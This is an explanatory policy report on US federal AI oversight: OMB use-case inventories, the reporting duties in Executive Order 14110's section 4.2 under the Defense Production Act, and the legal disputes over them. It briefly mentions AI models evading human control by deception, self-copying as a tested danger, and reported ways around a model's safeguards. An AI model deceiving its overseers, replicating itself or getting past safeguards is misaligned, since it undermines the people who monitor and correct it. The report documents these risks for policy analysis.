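The federal AI inventories had problems before the council could have improved them. In December 2023, GAO reported errors or gaps in 15 of the 20 inventories it had reviewed (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026, *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*). Two months later, GAO found that Homeland Security had not checked whether every entry on its list of AI uses for cybersecurity was AI.

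The 2024 inventory was much fuller, with 62 columns of information about each use in OMB's combined file, compared with ten in the 2023 file. FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* reports that the first version, released in December 2024, listed 1,757 uses at 37 agencies, up from 710 the year before. Agencies classed 227 of them as affecting rights or safety, and 145 of those were at Veterans Affairs. Neither Defense nor agencies with classified uses had to list their uses individually.

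Agencies' answers to the new questions showed how little they knew about some of their own systems. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* found that agencies reported having no documentation of the data behind at least 25 of the 227 uses and had no access to the source code for at least 105. Veterans Affairs was acquiring software to predict chronic diseases but said it was "unclear how the company obtained the data" on veterans' medical records. The departments of Justice, Education and Transportation had not yet published their inventories.

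These findings support the groups' complaint, but the evidence came from the agencies' own answers, which shows that disclosure had improved. Varoon Mathur, who had coordinated the inventory at the White House until that month, told Gizmodo that the exercise had been "profoundly useful" but needed follow-through.

After Trump revoked the order, the critics of M-24-10 defended the memorandum. In March 2025 the ACLU (2025) led a coalition asking OMB to keep its transparency rules and minimum safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) noted that the inventories had been central to AI policy in Trump's first term. M-24-10's replacement, M-25-21, preserved much of what the critics wanted. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that M-25-21 kept impact assessments, testing, monitoring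 and the waiver process for "high-impact" AI, a single category that replaced the separate rights and safety categories.

Das and colleagues tracked individual AI uses under the new rules, matching entries by title, description and office because OMB had not given the uses permanent identification numbers. They found 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 and listed again in 2025. Agencies classed 228 of these as high-impact. The other 44, about one in six, fell outside that category, so agencies no longer had to report on their impact assessments, monitoring and appeals.

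Agencies explained few of these changes. For 28 of the 44 uses, the rules did not require a reason, and agencies gave none for 18. Where OMB did require reasons, agencies often reused the same text. The Justice Department gave the same sentence for all 32 uses it had to justify, including some it had not classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. It wrote that the AI's output was not a "principal basis" for a significant decision, the test EPIC had criticized.

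Some of the 44 may have been reasonable corrections of overcautious labels. But the new category covered the same kinds of effects as the old ones, so the change in definition is unlikely to explain all 44. In at least one case, the Justice Department described the output of a LexisNexis database search tool identically in both years but still moved the tool out of the stricter group.

Agencies made these changes under M-25-21, after Trump had revoked the order that created the council, so the council did not cause them. But some of the missing information dates from when the order was in force. In 2024 the Justice Department did not say for any of its uses whether it involved personal information, even where OMB required an answer. In 2025 it answered for every use. Veterans Affairs had answered for nearly all of its uses in 2024, but in 2025 it left the question blank for all 159 that Das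 and colleagues could compare.

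## Disputes over pace, compulsory reporting and executive authority

Civil-liberties groups wanted stricter rules for agencies, but many Republicans and free-market analysts thought Biden had gone too far in section 4.2 of the order. That section used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report to the Commerce Department on their most powerful AI models.

### What developers had to report

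Section 4.2 of the order covered "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses.

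Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order also set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (100 trillion trillion arithmetic steps). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

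Developers had to tell Commerce about their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. Until the government published testing guidance, they had to include the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

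Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. On 11 September it proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. Every quarter, companies would report to Commerce any training run above 10^26 operations or any large cluster they planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send detailed questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer.

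The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and said that the order's minimum for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if 15 had to report.

The public had until 11 October to comment, and Commerce appears never to have finalized the rule. Georgetown University's policy database, AGORA (2024), listed it as unfinished that November. A site that tracks federal rules still showed only the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal (2024) in February 2026, more than a year after Trump revoked the order.

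### "Implemented" or "in progress"

The White House marked the reporting requirement as implemented in January 2024, but Stanford HAI marked it as in progress. The researchers relied mainly on a public remark in which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo discussed the survey but did not mention computing clusters. They also expected that resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress would make it harder to keep collecting the information.

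Three months after Stanford's last update, Commerce described the survey in its proposed rule. That description supports the White House's claim that Commerce had begun compulsory reporting on time. But the permanent system never started, so "in progress" was the better label for the whole task.

The survey may also have been too narrow. Commerce said the survey went to companies that were developing or planning dual-use models, but the order also covered people and organizations that owned large computing clusters without training such models. Those owners may not have received the survey.

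### The overreach case

Congressional Republicans objected early to the order's use of defense powers. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) quotes Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as saying the provision "moves us into a permission based approval process." Saif Khan, a Commerce adviser, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise". Khan's description fits the text better, since section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to approve or reject a model.

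The fullest public argument took place at a House hearing on 21 March 2024, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Nancy Mace, the Republican chair, called the order's use of the Defense Production Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". She argued that the act was for wars and temporary emergencies, but AI was here to stay, so the new powers had no natural end.

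The attorneys general of 20 states had made a similar argument in a letter to Raimondo. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted their view that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". Thierer said the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head".

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, pointed out that the United States already led the world in supplying AI. He argued that the president had no shortage to fix, and that making companies write reports would not increase production anyway. He also saw no limit to the justification for requiring the reports, which a later president could use to demand sensitive information from any industry.

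Some critics overstated what the order did. Section 4.2 required developers only to share test results, but Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the hearing that they would have to submit to government-run safety testing. Chilson complained that the order defined AI broadly enough to cover ordinary software, but the order took that definition from an existing statute, and the reporting duty had its own much narrower threshold.

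Mace's worry about secrecy had more substance. Hackers had broken into Raimondo's email the previous year, and Commerce was now collecting details of the country's most valuable AI systems. Almost eight months after sending out the survey, Commerce promised confidentiality in the proposed rule but also asked the public how it should collect and store this "extremely sensitive" information.

Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that Biden was doing a job Congress had neglected. Chilson had counted 28 AI bills before Congress, and Connolly noted that none had become law. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings, the Democrats' witness, also blamed Congress for the use of the Defense Production Act. These are good reasons to want the government to act, but they don't answer the objection that Congress had not authorized the reporting.

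No company or trade association testified. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reports that some technology lobbying groups had also questioned whether section 4.2 was legal.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Critics at the hearing focused on the act's powers over production, but Commerce relied on Section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the act. The section specifically allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

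Before Executive Order 14110, Commerce had often used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to survey industries important to defense, and it had surveyed the AI industry in 1994. When asked, however, Thierer and Chilson could not think of a time before the order when the act had been used to extract information from companies.

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) accepts that section 705 is broadly worded but argues that information collected under it must serve the act's purposes. The act defines "national defense" to include military and energy production, homeland security and critical infrastructure. Mehra argues that presidents have traditionally used the act to secure tangible goods such as vaccines, whereas the reports Biden required looked more like preparation for regulating AI. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine,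 which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency uses a power of great economic or political significance.

In the proposed rule, Commerce did try to connect the reports to defense. It said manufacturers were already using AI in military aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know which companies could build advanced models and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use. Commerce said the government also needed to know whether enemies could use the models to make weapons, so that it could decide whether to pay for defenses.

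Commerce's argument is stronger, at least for the safety and security information. Several aims that Mehra attributes to section 4.2, such as labeling AI-generated content and preventing job losses, appear instead in the order's general introduction. Section 4.2 refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and most of the dangers it lists are security threats. Mehra also thinks courts would probably let Trump require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses in order to counter foreign threats, which overlaps with what Commerce was already asking for.

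The Institute for Law & AI calls two of the main objections "legally dubious": that the Defense Production Act is only about production and that AI is not an emergency. But it finds Biden's use of section 705 unusually aggressive for peacetime. Commerce's earlier surveys each covered an industry at a single point in time, while section 4.2 required reports indefinitely. George H. W. Bush had warned in 1992 that using the power in peacetime, even for ordinary industry surveys, would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. A challenge to the permanent quarterly system would therefore have had a better chance than a challenge to the January survey.

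No court appears to have ruled on the question. The Institute for Law & AI knew of no lawsuit when it wrote its 2024 analysis, and Mehra was still discussing a hypothetical case in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order.

Chilson's warning about precedent looks stronger since February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, an AI company that did not want the Pentagon to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that Biden's order made it harder for a company to claim that the act does not cover AI at all. But Hegseth was probably threatening to use the act's power to compel contracts, which is far more coercive than the reporting that Republicans had called overreach. Biden's use of section 705 does not establish that the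 government can go that far.

### Why safety advocates wanted more

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, thought Commerce's proposed rule was too weak. In its submission to Commerce, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), the institute asked for broader quarterly reports that would reflect companies' safety tests more accurately, a confidential way for employees to report concerns, and a registry of large collections of AI chips.

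The proposals address a weakness in the system, which would have relied on companies to tell Commerce about planned large training runs and test results. Employees could have told Commerce about tests that a company left out or described misleadingly, and a chip registry could have revealed a large unreported cluster.

Commerce could not have used section 4.2 to stop a release, even with better information. A developer could have reported that its model helped testers design a biological weapon, then released the model without breaking the reporting rule. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a full system for licensing the most advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation.

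Supporters and critics of the order both wanted Congress to act, but they wanted different laws. Turner Lee asked Congress to pass laws on the issues the order covered. Thierer wanted a lighter national framework that would override state AI laws and avoid treating AI services as "guilty until proven innocent".

### Too fast or too slow

At the March hearing, Mace compared the order to a cattle drive and asked, "why the stampede?" She said Congress was moving cautiously because people were only beginning to understand AI's benefits and harms. Turner Lee replied that the technology was outpacing policy and that other countries would set the rules if the United States waited. She also denied that the White House had rushed into the order, which followed a year of work on voluntary standards and commitments from companies.

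Workload was part of the problem for agencies. Ben Buchanan, a White House science adviser, told Axios in spring 2024 that staff were doing the order's work in addition to their existing jobs. "We didn't take things off their plate," he said, explaining that AI was changing those jobs anyway. That explanation is more convincing for officials whose work already involved AI than for agencies that had to create new plans and safeguards with little new money.

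In February 2024, the Defense Department told Axios that a government shutdown would probably delay its work on a study of AI and biological risks. Short deadlines also affected the quality of some work, such as the risk assessments for critical infrastructure.

Under section 4.2, companies had to answer a compulsory survey more than seven months before Commerce invited public comment on the reporting system, and the comment period lasted only 30 days. The attorneys general called the process "opaque and undemocratic". Commerce could have answered part of that criticism by publishing the survey questions but not the companies' answers.

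After the rushed start, Commerce moved slowly. The order gave it 90 days to begin requiring reports but no deadline for defining its own technical thresholds. Commerce took more than ten months to propose the permanent rule, which left only about four months to finish it before Biden left office. An earlier proposal would have allowed more time for comment and made the rule more likely to be completed.

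### What survived revocation

When Trump revoked the order, he ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect the reports. The power to collect information under the Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so Trump could have restarted the reporting. Instead, his administration relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

Other work continued, sometimes on a different legal basis. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) based the AI use case inventories on the Advancing American AI Act, Biden's order and M-24-10. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cited the same act, along with M-25-21 and an order from Trump's first term. The inventories were relatively easy to keep because Congress had already required them.

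The AI Safety Institute still operates, but is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models, including one with its British counterpart. The National AI Research Resource had supported more than 150 research teams by October 2024 and has since supported more than 600. The 2024 framework for screening synthetic DNA orders still applies to federally funded life sciences research.

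CAISI's position is less secure than its continued work suggests. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that Trump's new AI order gave CAISI no role. The order told other agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers would let the government examine models up to 30 days before release, and it placed no formal requirements on developers. CAISI announced new agreements to test models while the White House was preparing the order, but had to take the announcement down, according to a person familiar with the matter.

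Making such testing compulsory would raise the question of authority again. In May 2026, the legal publication Lawfare found it unclear what law would let a president force developers to submit their models for vetting. But the administration has used other compulsory powers. In June it used export controls to temporarily restrict foreigners' access to an Anthropic model, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.

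Most federal AI policy in 2026 still rests on presidential action. Trump has used executive orders to speed up permits for data centers, promote AI exports and challenge state AI laws. He has used presidential memoranda to set policy on AI for national security. In March 2026, his administration asked Congress for a national AI standard that would override some state laws.

Outsiders also still have trouble checking the results of Trump's AI Action Plan. By August 2026, the Wilson Center could confirm a completed public result for only 7 of the plan's 103 recommendations. It classed 54 as partly implemented, 9 as in progress and 33 as not publicly verifiable. The center recommends that Congress provide lasting legal authority and money where executive action is not enough, and require regular public reports on all 103.
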